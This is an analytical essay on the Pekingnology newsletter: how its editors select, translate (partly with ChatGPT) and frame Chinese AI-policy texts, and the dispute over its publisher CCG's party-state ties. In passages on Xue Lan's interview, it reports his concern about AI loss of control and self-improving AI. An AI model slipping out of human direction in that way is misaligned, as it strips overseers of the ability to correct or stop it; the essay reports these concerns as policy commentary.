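# How Western analysts use and criticise Pekingnology as a source on Chinese AI debate

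## What Pekingnology is and how a Chinese text becomes a post

Pekingnology is an English-language newsletter about China. Zichen Wang, a former reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, founded it in 2020 and still edits it. Much of it is Chinese speeches, essays and interviews in English translation, with an introduction by the editors. Some of these texts are about artificial intelligence (AI).

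Readers without Chinese need such a go-between because the people who shape Chinese AI policy mostly address one another in Chinese. After the computer scientist Tan Tieniu lectured on AI to the standing committee of China's legislature, translators began an English version for ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations. DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy documents, published the finished version as Tan's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018). More recently, the Chinese business outlet Yicai published *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), an account of its interview with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Xue suggested technical red lines for AI, modelled on the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. A browser can turn that page into rough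 English in seconds, but the reader still has to know that the page exists, who Xue is and how much his opinion counts in Beijing. Ye, a reporter at the *South China Morning Post*, described Western readers relying on newsletter editors they trust for this, above all Bill Bishop of Sinocism.

Translators have a restricted supply of Chinese texts to draw on. The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the state bodies it directs, sets the limits of permitted speech, which is what people can publish in China without censorship or punishment. Permitted speech is wider than the official line. In 2024, for example, a reporter at the state-owned *Beijing News* exposed a cooking oil scandal and kept his job. But people who write for Chinese websites and newspapers know that limits exist, and a translator cannot restore what they leave out.

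### From Xinhua to a think tank

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in Shandong province in 2011 and then worked for Xinhua for more than 11 years. ChinaFile (2025) lists postings in Harbin, Jinan, Brussels and Beijing. He started Pekingnology as a personal project in May 2020 while in Brussels, where he spent 29 months covering the European Union. Wang describes the newsletter on its About page as unusual because it began inside the state apparatus "without official approval".

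That claim rests on Wang's word. It matters to him because three months earlier the US State Department had designated Xinhua and four other Chinese outlets as operatives of the state, as Ding recounts in *Telling Real News from Propaganda*. Newsletters by Chinese journalists still attract suspicion. *How Chinese state media are quietly targeting "elites" via Substack* (Whipling, 2025) reported that state media regard such newsletters as a way to reach influential Westerners, and that several present themselves as independent although their writers' employers describe them otherwise. This is a reason to ask who is behind any such newsletter, but it does not establish how Pekingnology began.

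Wang left Xinhua in October 2022 for the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank. CCG is legally a non-governmental organisation, but critics dispute its independence. Wang brought Pekingnology with him by agreement and remained its editor. He writes that CCG takes no position on the newsletter's content. From July 2024 to July 2025 he was on leave at Princeton University, where he earned a master's degree in public policy on a full fellowship. He returned to CCG and became its deputy secretary-general in December 2025.

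He also edits The East is Read, which CCG publishes and which draws mostly on mainland Chinese sources. He no longer produces Pekingnology alone, as Yuxuan Jia, associate editor of The East is Read since July 2023, also signs Pekingnology posts.

Pekingnology publishes other material alongside translations. Its most-read posts include Wang's review of science reporting in the *South China Morning Post*, a transcript of the Chinese foreign minister at the Munich Security Conference, and a 2020 talk by the chief executive of the investment firm that owns the AI company DeepSeek. An analyst who cites "Pekingnology" may therefore be citing a minister, an executive or Wang.

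### How the editors make a post

Wang locates, highlights, summarises, translates and annotates Chinese policy discussions, according to *Zichen Wang*, his biography at the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank. The first step is finding a text, often on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app where scholars and institutes keep public blogs. Texts also come from the official press. In the summer of 2026 the newsletter took one text by Xue Lan from a Tsinghua institute's WeChat blog and another, an interview, from the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper.

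A translation can appear months after the Chinese original. On 2 August 2026 Pekingnology (2026) carried an essay on investment by Xu Gao, chief economist of Bank of China International (China). Xu had written it as a book chapter about the government's annual work report and posted it on his WeChat blog on 31 May. Jia published the translation three days after the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, had met to discuss the economy. Her introduction spends four paragraphs on that meeting and related policy before turning to Xu. A hurried reader could mistake the essay for a reaction to the July meeting, although Jia gives the date and a link to the Chinese original.

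It is less clear whether the editors ask authors before translating their work. Wang does not mention doing so on the About page. Xue Lan knew about the translation of his speech, since he revised it, but the editors mention no review by Xue in their introduction to the *People's Daily* interview, and none by Xu Gao in the introduction to his essay. A reader can therefore count on the editors having contacted the author only where they mention it.

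Wang is open about the use of AI, "especially ChatGPT". He writes that AI often produces the first version of a translation, which people then review, correct and edit before publication. The Xue speech has no label showing whether its English version began this way. Sinocism has been more specific in at least one case. Its English version of Li's *Strengthening Translation Capacity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from a Chinese social science newspaper, is labelled "Translated by ChatGPT, edited by Sinocism.com".

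The human correction matters because an AI translation can read fluently yet settle an ambiguity the wrong way, and nothing in the English reveals the error. This is now a bigger worry than incoherence. A professional translator whose essay appeared in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* found that AI still became incoherent when a text was complex or its connotations subtle, but she was writing about an earlier generation of models and about translation from English into Chinese.

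One example is the headline of the *People's Daily* interview, which describes AI's challenge to human *zhutixing* (主体性), a philosophical term for being a subject who acts rather than an object acted upon. Pekingnology (2026) translates the phrase as "human agency". That is a sensible choice, but the translation could also have used "subjectivity", which would have pointed the reader towards consciousness and the self. "Agency" brings the phrase closer to the English-language debate about AI agents. Someone reading only the English cannot see that the translation involved this choice.

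For his own commentary, Wang writes that he nearly always works out the points and the logic connecting them, and ChatGPT helps turn them into a readable draft, then polishes and copy-edits it. English is not his first language, and he acknowledges that some readers find the result "AI-generated". He checks and edits every piece.

The two uses carry different risks for an analyst. Anyone who reads Chinese can check a translation against the original. A commentary has no original, so its reliability depends on whether Wang stands behind it, which he says he does. Analysts should not read meaning into a well-placed Beijing writer's choice of one English word over another here, because the word may have come from ChatGPT. This is all Wang's own description of his practice, and he does not give error rates or say how long the checking takes.

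Finally, the editors add a headline, introduction, links and notes. Xu Gao's Chinese title means roughly "Promoting effective investment requires clarifying three questions". Jia keeps close to that in the title above the translated text, but the post's headline refers to three questions that "China Must Clarify", which sounds more like advice to a government. The translation also links to English versions of the official documents Xu quotes, which helps readers who could not have found them from the Chinese.

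In the *People's Daily* interview, Xue discusses public attitudes, data, the Global South and the Party's history of learning from science. The editors introduce it with news of planned talks between China and the United States on AI safety, and recommend it for what it shows about Xue's thinking on risk and China's role. Xue does discuss both subjects, but because the editors emphasise them in the introduction, an American reader starts the interview with them in mind.

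### Xue Lan's speech on the social application of AI

Xue gave the speech at a 2026 Tsinghua conference on the digital economy, and another Tsinghua institute published the text on its WeChat blog on 30 July. The long English version, Xue (2026), in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, makes a single argument, that better models will not by themselves change an economy.

Xue criticises technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He sees it in predictions that artificial general intelligence is two or three years away and that trillions of dollars in growth must follow. He counters that most industries have been slow to adopt AI. Reports said years ago that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, yet nobody has settled who takes responsibility when a life is at stake. When Xue's group visited the United States for research,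 officials at the California Public Utilities Commission said self-driving technology was ready for long-haul trucking, but they expected slow adoption because the drivers' unions opposed it.

The speech centres on a history of the car in three phases. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were amusements for the rich, and horses still did the work. Between about 1910 and 1945, a system developed around the car. Ford made cars cheap, governments built roads, and filling stations, loans, insurance, driving licences, traffic lights and traffic law followed. Each of these made cars more useful and so increased demand for them. After 1945, the car reshaped society, bringing suburbs, shopping malls and global oil politics.

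Today's large language models, Xue suggests, may be like the engines of the first phase. What AI lacks is its roads and traffic rules, and he groups these under three heads:

- physical infrastructure, which includes chips, data centres, networks and electricity;
- institutions, such as rules on who owns data and who is liable when a system fails, along with auditing, certification and trial zones for new products;
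- organisations and culture, where firms have to redesign whole workflows around AI instead of dropping it into old ones, and the public has to trust the result.

Xue thinks China has an advantage on the last of these, because surveys find that its citizens view AI favourably, though the young and the well educated are more familiar with it than others. He ends by arguing that building such a system is the foundation for China's move from following technology to shaping it.

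The analogy is persuasive about the order of events but less so about their speed. The system around cars took half a century to develop, whereas Xue, in the *People's Daily* interview, compares the arrival of new technology today to a tsunami. If he is right, society may not get a long middle phase in which to build the system that new technology needs.

The editors' summary is fair but tighter than the text. According to their subtitle, Xue argues that the "winners of the AI era" will be those who join technology to infrastructure, institutions and social trust. Xue begins his conclusion more hesitantly, saying that some scholars have noted that the next stage of competition *may* not be only about technology. He then names four things that will bring an advantage. The subtitle omits one of them, the capacity of organisations to change, which he discussed for a good part of the speech.

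The editors say Xue "kindly reviewed and revised" the translation, which helps its accuracy a great deal. His field has settled English terms, such as "sociotechnical system", "coevolution" and "actor-network theory", that a translator working from the Chinese can easily miss. He also knows which meaning he intended where a Chinese sentence is ambiguous. Analysts can quote the English as wording Xue has approved, which they can't do with most translations.

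After Xue's revisions, the English is no longer simply a record of what appeared on 30 July. An author revising for foreign readers can soften a line, add an explanation or drop a remark meant for the people in the room, and the editors do not mark what Xue changed. Some journalists object to any such review. In Lingua Sinica's *Meet China's One-Person Indie Outlet*, an independent Chinese reporter recalls bristling whenever the subject of an article asked to see it before publication. That objection has less force here because the speech is Xue's own, not a report about him. Still, the revised text is better evidence of what Xue wants English readers to know of his position than of what he told a Chinese audience. He did keep the closing passage about China as a shaper of global technology, which an author intent on reassuring foreigners might have cut.

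The revision also missed some errors. In the English version, Ford introduces the Model T in 1913, but the car dates from 1908, and 1913 is the year of Ford's moving assembly line. The anthropologist "Alan McFarlane" is almost certainly Alan Macfarlane of Cambridge. Names are easily misspelled when they pass into Chinese characters and back, and this error must have arisen in the translation into English. The wrong date could be Xue's or the translator's, and only the WeChat text can show which.

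Xue was already making the argument in the English post five weeks before the speech appeared in Chinese, so neither the translation nor the revision invented it. TMTPost's *薛澜达沃斯警示* (2026), a short item dated 23 June, before the speech, reports him making the same case at the Summer Davos forum. He said there that the world watches the race between models and overlooks how slowly companies and universities adopt them, and that pursuing speed without the supporting systems is like sending cars out with no roads or filling stations. He asked for data centres and energy, as well as regulation.

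The item doesn't help with the wording, but it gives a hint of what can get lost. TMTPost sums up the state of AI adoption with a Chinese idiom, loud thunder and small raindrops. The corresponding sentence in the English speech has "much anticipation but little tangible progress", which may be a faithful translation of an equally plain original, or may have lost the idiom in translation.

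## Which AI texts it selects and what they leave out

Pekingnology publishes little on AI, and it published even less before August 2026. Its index, *Sitemap* (2026), lists 163 titles, 14 of them clearly about AI. The index gives no dates, but its newest titles refer to that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen as upcoming. Eleven of the 14 came after Xu Gao's essay on investment, which ran on 2 August. The other three appeared in the seven months before it: a post headed "China's Spring Festival AI war", a transcript of an event in Washington, and an essay on jobs.

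Early 2025 looks similar. Pekingnology's *Sitemap* (2025) lists 60 titles from January to about 1 May. Four concern AI, all of them about DeepSeek or the investment firm behind it. These four date from late January to mid-February, when DeepSeek was widely covered in the news.

The editors seem to cover AI when foreigners are already asking about it. In August 2026 foreigners had much to ask about, because talks between China and the United States were planned for only weeks later. The number of posts is therefore a poor measure of how much people in Beijing discuss AI. Counting posts by title also misses those that discuss AI without mentioning it in the title, and includes some first published elsewhere. In June 2026, three entries on Pekingnology's home page had first run in The East is Read or in CCG Update, a third newsletter from the same think tank.

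### Who is speaking, and to whom

Readers can easily credit Pekingnology with texts that it only links to. Below the *People's Daily* interview with Xue Lan, it links to four other pieces on AI, by Xiao Qian, Shen Yan, Cai Fang and Zhang Ming. The pieces by Xiao, Shen and Cai ran in The East is Read. Zhang's probably did too, since it is missing from Pekingnology's 2026 list. Pekingnology did carry a different essay by Cai, from *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party school that trains senior officials. Xiao's article began as an English opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, *US-China AI Race Must Balance Security and Openness* (2026).

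| Speaker | Institution | First appearance | Subject | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | Conference speech, 2026 | How AI spreads through an economy | Pekingnology |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | *People's Daily*, July 2026 | AI risk and China's role | Pekingnology |
| Xue Lan and Zeng Yi | Tsinghua; Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Panel in Washington, April 2026 | Dangers of advanced AI | Pekingnology |
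| Cai Fang | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | *Study Times*, June 2026 | Jobs and welfare | Pekingnology |
| Cai Fang | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Cai's latest book | Jobs | The East is Read |
| Xiao Qian | Tsinghua University | *South China Morning Post*, April 2026 | The US-China race | The East is Read |
| Shen Yan | Peking University | Unclear | The American AI boom | The East is Read |
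| Zhang Ming | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Excerpt on Zhang's WeChat blog | AI, growth and winner-take-all markets | Probably The East is Read |

The third column matters most to an analyst because it usually shows whom the author was addressing. Xiao, for example, wrote *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* for English readers from the start. The editors introduced it with a Reuters report that American diplomats had orders to raise concerns abroad about Chinese firms copying American models. Xiao's argument that security barriers could stifle AI development everywhere is good evidence of what a Tsinghua scholar wants foreigners to hear, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese scholars tell each other.

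Cai was addressing officials. In Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026), he argues that AI will first displace office workers of average skill, then experts, and then, once companies combine it with robots, manual workers. Companies replace workers because the return is immediate, whereas the return on creating jobs comes later and goes largely to society. Cai wants public policy to make up the difference by sharing those later gains in advance. Cai's *Theorising AI’s impact on China’s employment future*, the piece in The East is Read, covers similar ground, and the Washington think tank CSIS has translated him on the subject too, in Cai's *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*

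A quick reader could misunderstand two details of the *Study Times* essay. Cai uses the word "alignment", which AI safety researchers use for making a system's behaviour match what people intend. He mentions something close to that meaning, but then says AI should align with "an employment-friendly model of development", so it would be a mistake to count this use of the word as a sign of interest in AI safety. In his last paragraph, Cai also suggests that universal basic income could inform changes to China's welfare system, including an unconditional basic pension for all older people. Just before this, he says that any widening of social security should come "within appropriate limits and at a measured, gradual pace". The editors put the pension in their subtitle and opening sentence without that qualification. They were right to see it as newsworthy, but in *Study Times* it appeared as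 a closing example.

Shen's *Three warnings of the U.S.’s AI predicament* lists an investment bubble, a strained power grid and threatened jobs in the United States. The editors' subtitle describes these as warnings for China's own AI push. A Chinese economist can comfortably raise doubts about spending at home by describing American problems, and the subtitle helps foreign readers who might take the essay for simple criticism of America.

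### Missing voices

Xue Lan features in three of the 14 AI posts on Pekingnology's 2026 list, and Henry Huiyao Wang, the president of CCG, is the named author of two more. The posts draw on fewer institutions than the number of names suggests, since the byline of Xiao's *Beyond the AI race* lists Xiao as vice-dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads. Economists supply much of the rest. The East is Read's *Sitemap* (2025) has 128 titles. Two are plainly about AI, one by Lu Ming on what local governments can learn from DeepSeek and one by Gordon Liu on the price of healthcare.

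Pekingnology covers AI companies but rarely publishes anyone explaining how they build or test a model. Two of the 2026 posts feature Huawei's Eric Xu and Guo Ping, and others concern ByteDance and the AI model Kimi. In early 2025 the newsletter published remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Lu Zhengzhe, the chief executive of its parent firm, but both were talking about investment.

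On a panel in Washington convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng Yi described a safety benchmark that sorts threats from AI into 94 classes, and said his institute had found a parallel for each in human society. He also argued, by analogy with Gödel's and Turing's results on the limits of mathematics, that a provably safe AI may be impossible. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* puts the two Chinese speakers' remarks first, followed by the full transcript. The editors also report the hostile reaction from Fox News, the *Washington Post*'s editorial page and the US treasury secretary, which they could easily have left out. They misdate the event as "Last Friday (April 30)". Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) places it on Wednesday 29 April. It was already the 30th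 in Beijing, but that was a Thursday.

Going by the titles, no Chinese regulator explains a rule in these posts, and no officer or defence scholar discusses military AI. The editors do regularly publish on other military subjects, such as naval patrols and Taiwan. No title points to a critic of the Chinese state's own use of AI, for instance in surveillance or censorship. The newsletter is bolder on other subjects. Its 2026 posts include "Hebei's Villages Are Freezing", "SHEIN Muzzles Chinese Media" and one on an apparent private reply from China's top court about discrimination against gay people.

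Outsiders cannot easily tell why the AI posts are tamer. Chinese authors may not be publishing sharper texts on AI, or the editors may be passing over them. Settling the question would require a list of the texts the editors read and rejected.

Cai writes about people displaced by AI, but readers have to look elsewhere for workers' own accounts. In *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, Chan and Fu (2026) reported on Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs. Two weeks later, Fei and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs.

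The selection includes some disagreement. According to the headline on Eric Xu's post, China "May Come to Share" American concerns about AI risk as its technology advances, which implies that it does not fully share them yet. Someone who had read only Xue Lan could easily think that it already does.

### Xue Lan in the *People's Daily*

Xue gave his interview during the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi Jinping had just used the conference to call for more international efforts to guide AI and to criticise American curbs on sharing technology, as PBS News's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reported. The interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, repeatedly asks about that policy. Pekingnology's title, "China's AI Responsibility and Global Action", fits most of the conversation better than the Chinese headline about human agency, which is closer to where the conversation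 ends.

Xue sorts the risks of AI into three kinds: misuse, loss of control, and effects across society. He calls loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop, "the most concerning one" and says it has already begun to emerge. Yang suggests that a partnership between people and AI would mean recognising AI as an agent in its own right. Xue expects that to be contentious and answers, "My own view is that humanity must retain ultimate control".

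He then says that a growing number of people in the industry are asking whether to pause. Yang asks whether a pause could work. Xue does not answer, but describes a cycle in which AI improves itself without engineers and says that people must avoid reaching that stage. Quoting this interview as a Chinese government adviser's endorsement of a pause would be wrong, though Xue may well have gone further elsewhere. On the Sanders panel, Zeng said that he, Xue and the American physicist Max Tegmark had all backed a statement on stopping superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

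It also matters who introduced the praise for Xi and the Party. A good deal of it comes from Yang, who remarks, for example, that the policy reflects the Party's deep concern for humanity. Xue follows Yang's lead when he says that the Party adapts and is good at learning. But Xue's warmest line, about the "vision and foresight" of Xi's approach, answers a general remark by Yang about technology and responsibility that did not mention Xi.

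Xue's praise is very weak evidence of what he believes, because a senior professor who advises the government would have reason to say such things in the Party's main newspaper even if he didn't believe them. His fears are better evidence, because Yang's question didn't require him to rank the risks or to put loss of control first. Those fears don't make him a dissenter, though. The subject is well within permitted speech, and in April 2026 China Daily, a state newspaper, carried an article that also named loss of control over superintelligence as a category of risk.

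Comparing what Xue tells different audiences is a better test of what he thinks. He spoke to Sanders's panel three months before the *People's Daily* interview. He spoke in English, so translation is not an issue, and the extract published by his own institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, agrees closely with Pekingnology's version. He told both audiences that governance moves more slowly than technology. To the Americans he added that China's system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there" and proposed that the two countries work together on safety. In the *People's Daily* he says that no other country is as proactive as China, and that there is little reason to expect more from the United States at present. His boast about China is in tension with his admission in the same interview that governments tend to fall behind when making rules.

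What Xue says about China and America depends on his audience, so an analyst should discount it. His worry about control varies less. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, names Xue, Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao among the leaders of China's AI safety institute. It reports that all three have voiced concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. That report and the technical red lines Xue proposed to Yicai are enough to attribute the worry to Xue himself.

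Xue gives little detail about government policy, naming no test that a model must pass, no agency that would stop one and no date for a new rule. The interview shows that the editors of the *People's Daily* were willing to print a warning about loss of control and a demand for ultimate human control, but not what ministries were discussing at the time. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, Reuters had reported nine days before Xi's remarks that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and another AI company, Z.ai, to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. Xue described how Chinese companies would help poorer countries adopt AI but did not mention such curbs, though both may be part of Chinese policy.

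### Barmé's criticism

Geremie Barmé, a historian of China, makes the sharpest published criticism of what Pekingnology selects in his introduction to an essay from the newsletter, which he reprinted in China Heritage's *Xi Jinping's Silos*. He places Pekingnology among "officially tolerated quasi-independent publications" that make up a "grey information economy". He argues that writers in this economy know how to raise a pressing problem while avoiding its origin in the political system, and may offer partial cures. He describes the result with the Chinese phrase *xiao ma da bang mang* (小骂大帮忙), which means a small scolding that is a big help.

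The essay has nothing to do with AI. Its author, Lü Dewen, is a sociologist at Wuhan University who complains that Chinese society has broken up into silos. He points to Peking and Tsinghua universities, which admit each other's staff and students but keep the public out, to housing compounds with gates and guards, and to government departments that refuse to share even basic data. Barmé dates both his introduction and the post to 8 January 2023, but the year must be 2024, because Lü discusses an arrangement between the two universities that began on 1 January 2024.

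Barmé objects that Lü has the wrong culprit. He writes that the Party fears people who cross boundaries and form communities of their own, and does not mind silos. He thinks Lü and Wang both know this, and he extends the charge to Wang's editing. *Wuhan University professor blasts security- and selfishness-driven fragmentation* (Zichen Wang, 2024) states that the bold type is Wang's own, and Barmé reads it as further winking commentary.

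The text partly supports him. Lü blames selfish departments and property owners, and never the Party's leaders. Where he attacks pointless digital paperwork, the English version adds a passage from the Party's own cyberspace commission condemning the same thing, which gives his complaint official backing. But Lü also criticises the government more broadly, saying that it has turned emergency measures into normal practice and that local data platforms are unlikely to succeed "under the current system".

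Barmé calls such writing a well-honed art that lets people convey "uncomfortable truths" within the limits of permitted speech, which is also the best argument for reading Pekingnology. Some of the editors' selections go further than he describes. In *The Politics of Policy Research in China*, which Pekingnology also lists, Zhao reflects on policy research after a career as a rural policy official. According to the editors' summary, representing the people "is no substitute for letting them represent themselves", a view that is hard to describe as stepping around the system.

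No published critic appears to have addressed Pekingnology's AI posts specifically, but Barmé's argument fits them fairly well. In these posts, Xue and Cai attribute problems to the technology, companies or market incentives, and they usually propose a more active state as the remedy. Xue lists malicious use as his first category of risk but never mentions a government as a possible malicious user.

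The argument applies less well to loss of control, which Xue doesn't need to write about indirectly. He states his fear openly in the Party's newspaper, and a reader trained to look for hints could miss the plain meaning.

Barmé also quotes the Hungarian writer Miklós Haraszti, who wrote under an earlier communist government that opinions voiced between the lines are not alien to the state but "perhaps simply premature". Cai's unconditional pension may be such an opinion. It appeared on the front page of a Party newspaper as one example among several. Analysts can find out by watching whether it later appears in a government document.

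## CCG's ties to the party-state and what they imply for the newsletter

Barmé's complaint could apply to almost anything that appears legally in China. Critics of CCG make the narrower charge that the think tank behind Pekingnology helps the Party win over foreigners while presenting itself as independent. Their evidence mostly concerns Wang Huiyao, CCG's president, who founded it in 2008 with Mable Lu Miao and publishes in English as Henry Huiyao Wang. The newsletter's editor, Zichen Wang, is a different person, who joined CCG in October 2022, after nearly everything the critics cite had happened.

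### United front work and the WRSA

United front work is the Party's effort to win over and guide people and groups outside it, at home and abroad. Alex Joske, an Australian researcher, describes it in The Strategist's *The party speaks for you* (2020) as the job of a network of Party and state agencies. These agencies focus particularly on groups that claim to represent civil society, and they often hide the Party's role. In The China Story's *Neican* (2020), Yun Jiang and Adam Ni discuss a Party directive on united front work among private businesses, and describe the system as operating mainly inside China.

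The term is also very broad. According to *What should Australia do about…*, an Australian policy brief from China Matters, every agency of the Party, state and army is officially tasked with united front work, and every Party member has a duty to do it. A "united front link" can therefore mean anything from covert interference abroad to a seat on an advisory committee, so an analyst has to ask what the link consists of.

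CCG is tied to the party-state mainly through the Western Returned Scholars Association (WRSA), a century-old organisation for Chinese people who have studied abroad. Grünberg and Stec (2024) point out in *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* that the WRSA describes itself as led by the Party's Central Secretariat, with the United Front Work Department managing it on the Secretariat's behalf. According to Sinopsis' *The CCP's Grand United Front abroad*, the WRSA and similar bodies have become more important because many of China's brightest students stay abroad after graduating and work in advanced research.

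### The case against CCG's independence

Wang Huiyao began his career at China's foreign trade ministry, then studied and worked in Canada, and at one point represented Quebec's trade interests in Hong Kong. In 2015 Premier Li Keqiang appointed him to an advisory post as a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Grünberg and Stec call him a former "State Counselor", which is easy to confuse with State Councillor, a senior rank within the cabinet. Wang has also sat on the central committee of the Jiusan Society, one of eight minor parties that operate under the Communist Party's leadership, and served as a director of the China Overseas Friendship Association, which belongs to the United Front Work Department.

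Wang has not hidden his advisory work for the government. The Wire China's *Henry Huiyao Wang on How China Views the Trade War* (2025) introduces him as an adviser to several government bodies. He also did not always hide his WRSA role from Americans. When he spoke at Brookings (2010), the Washington think tank, his host introduced him as the founding director of CCG and a vice-chairman of the WRSA.

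Wang Huiyao did not tell Western audiences that he had advised the United Front Work Department. This came out in May 2018, after the Wilson Center in Washington had invited him to a panel on Chinese influence operations. Marco Rubio, then a senator and chair of a congressional commission on China, wrote to the centre asking it to disclose Wang's affiliation with the department. *Foreign Policy* reported the letter two days before the event, and Wang did not take part. Jonas Parello-Plesner was a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank. Within the week, he discussed what he called "the curious case of Mr. Wang" in *Raising the Red Flag* (Parello-Plesner, 2018).

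Sara Fischer and Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian reported the most damaging detail five years later, in Axios' *Semafor's China problem*. Wang Huiyao's Chinese biography on CCG's website had listed the advisory post, but his English one had not. He deleted the post from the Chinese version after *Foreign Policy* reported the affiliation. CCG responded in 2018 that *Foreign Policy*'s article "does not accurately reflect how nonprofits work in China", objecting to its interpretation without disputing that he held the post. American institutions do not seem to have found the affair disqualifying. He visited the Council on Foreign Relations and the Heritage Foundation instead, and the Wilson Center had him back in 2019.

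Joske's full report, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) published in June 2020, shifted the argument from Wang Huiyao to CCG itself. Fox News quotes ASPI ranking the creation of CCG among the WRSA's "most successful activities". Axios quotes Joske calling Wang Huiyao an adviser to the United Front Work Department and an important figure in China's strategy for recruiting talent from abroad. Axios dates that description to 2018, but it probably comes from the 2020 report.

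Fischer and Allen-Ebrahimian reported on CCG in March 2023 because Semafor, a new American media company, had just announced a platform for business leaders called "China and Global Business", with CCG as a partner and Wang Huiyao on its board. They found an October 2015 statement on CCG's website that named a committee of the WRSA as one of two bodies that had initiated CCG. A CCG spokesperson replied that staff had described this "incorrectly" while trying to keep a non-governmental think tank alive in a "formidable institutional environment", and had claimed the most plausible link to an established organisation. The spokesperson said that two individuals founded CCG and that the WRSA has never led, overseen, regulated or financed it. CCG made the same case at the end of March in a statement called "Facts about CCG".

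CCG's correction is odd because it says staff claimed the link because it was useful in China, not through carelessness. If that is true, CCG told a Chinese audience in 2015 that it had the link and told a Western audience in 2023 that it did not, and each version was convenient at the time.

The account of its origins that CCG now disowns appears in an American source as well as in the press release. USC U.S.-China Institute's *Western Returned Scholars Association delegation visits USCI*, an undated notice, states that the WRSA "has created a think tank", CCG. The hosts presumably learned this from their guests, who included both of CCG's founders. Wang Huiyao attended as a vice-chairman of the WRSA and Miao Lu as a research associate of its policy advisory committee. The founders were therefore working within the WRSA while they ran CCG.

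That makes it hard to accept CCG's claim that the two bodies were separate from the start, but it does not show that the WRSA directs CCG's work. Axios cites no payment or instruction from the WRSA. There is also less evidence than the number of critics would lead a reader to expect, because they draw on one another. Allen-Ebrahimian wrote the *Foreign Policy* report and co-wrote the Axios one, Axios quotes Joske, and Fox News relies on ASPI. Much of the evidence consists of a biography and a press statement that CCG itself published.

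### A private think tank under official supervision

In a report for MERICS, a German research institute on China, Grünberg and Stec say CCG is probably "more closely entwined with party-state structures than it wants to let on". They give its main tasks as promoting Beijing's official narratives abroad and testing how foreigners respond to policy ideas without Beijing having to commit itself. CCG's defenders can point out that the same report lists it as "Private, without official governmental affiliation", and that *Think tanks with Chinese characteristics* (2023), a scholarly review, also calls it non-governmental.

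Part of their evidence is that Wang Huiyao stayed on the WRSA's council until 2021, although they concede that this isn't direct confirmation. CCG has described his role there as advisory, and responded to the MERICS report by saying that it belongs to neither the government nor the Party. The council seat shows that the Party trusted him, but it is weak evidence of who decides what CCG publishes.

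The rules for all private think tanks are better evidence on that point. Grünberg and Stec explain that since 2017 each has needed a sponsor, either a government unit or the Federation of Social Science. The sponsor reviews the think tank's ideological work, staffing, seminars and dealings with foreigners. A think tank that loses its sponsor can lose its legal registration. The authorities closed Unirule, a well-known institute of liberal economists, in 2019. CCG may be right that the WRSA does not oversee it, but these rules require some official body to do so.

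CCG's funding may not be entirely private either. CCG has said that private and corporate donors provide most of its money and that the government provides none. Zichen Wang gives a more careful account on Pekingnology's About page. He writes that the government has no budget for CCG, but that besides donations and grants it earns money from services to the "public and private sectors", including research, training and events. Public bodies can therefore be paying customers. He gives no amounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether CCG could afford to lose their business. CCG also has foreign customers, such as Semafor, which agreed to pay it for securing official approvals and inviting Chinese speakers.

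Zichen Wang also lists CCG's credentials: consultative status at the United Nations as a non-governmental organisation, a "4A" rating from Beijing's civil affairs department, and a place among the 50 "best independent think tanks" in a University of Pennsylvania index. These show that CCG is established and well regarded, but not whether an official can tell it what to do, and the 4A rating comes from a government department.

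CCG's defenders could fairly cite the trouble it has had at home. In 2021 it hosted an event at which Chinese scholars spoke bluntly about China's image abroad and criticised the country's foreign propaganda for copying its domestic propaganda. Posts about the event then began to disappear from Chinese media. Nationalists had called Wang Huiyao a traitor in 2020 for supporting easier permanent residence for foreigners, and they attacked CCG again in October 2025 after it praised a new visa for young science and technology graduates.

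The nationalist attacks are weak evidence of CCG's independence. The justice ministry had drafted the residence rules, and the visa was government policy, so in both cases CCG was attacked for agreeing with the government. The 2021 event is stronger evidence, since a reliable mouthpiece does not usually need censoring, but the speakers were asking how China could persuade foreigners better, a goal the Party shares. At a CCG seminar in October 2023, think-tank scholars complained about slow approval for foreign travel and about having to repeat official messages that convince nobody. Grünberg and Stec learned of this from CCG Update, a newsletter that Zichen Wang now edits, so their account of the limits on Chinese think tanks depends partly on CCG's willingness to publicise them.

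Hayward (2018), who interviewed Chinese think-tank scholars, argues that Western observers too often treat independence as the main test of a Chinese think tank, and so miss the political struggle over who gets to influence policy. That seems right for CCG, a well-connected private organisation that works under official supervision and lobbies for an open, internationally minded China. It has its own preferences, which sometimes anger nationalists, but little room to oppose the leadership in public.

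### From the publisher to the newsletter

None of these critics cites a case in which CCG or a Party body ordered, blocked or rewrote a Pekingnology post, and no such case appears to be on the public record. This is only mildly reassuring, because an editor who has spent his career in Chinese institutions seldom needs instructions, and readers cannot see which texts he decided not to translate.

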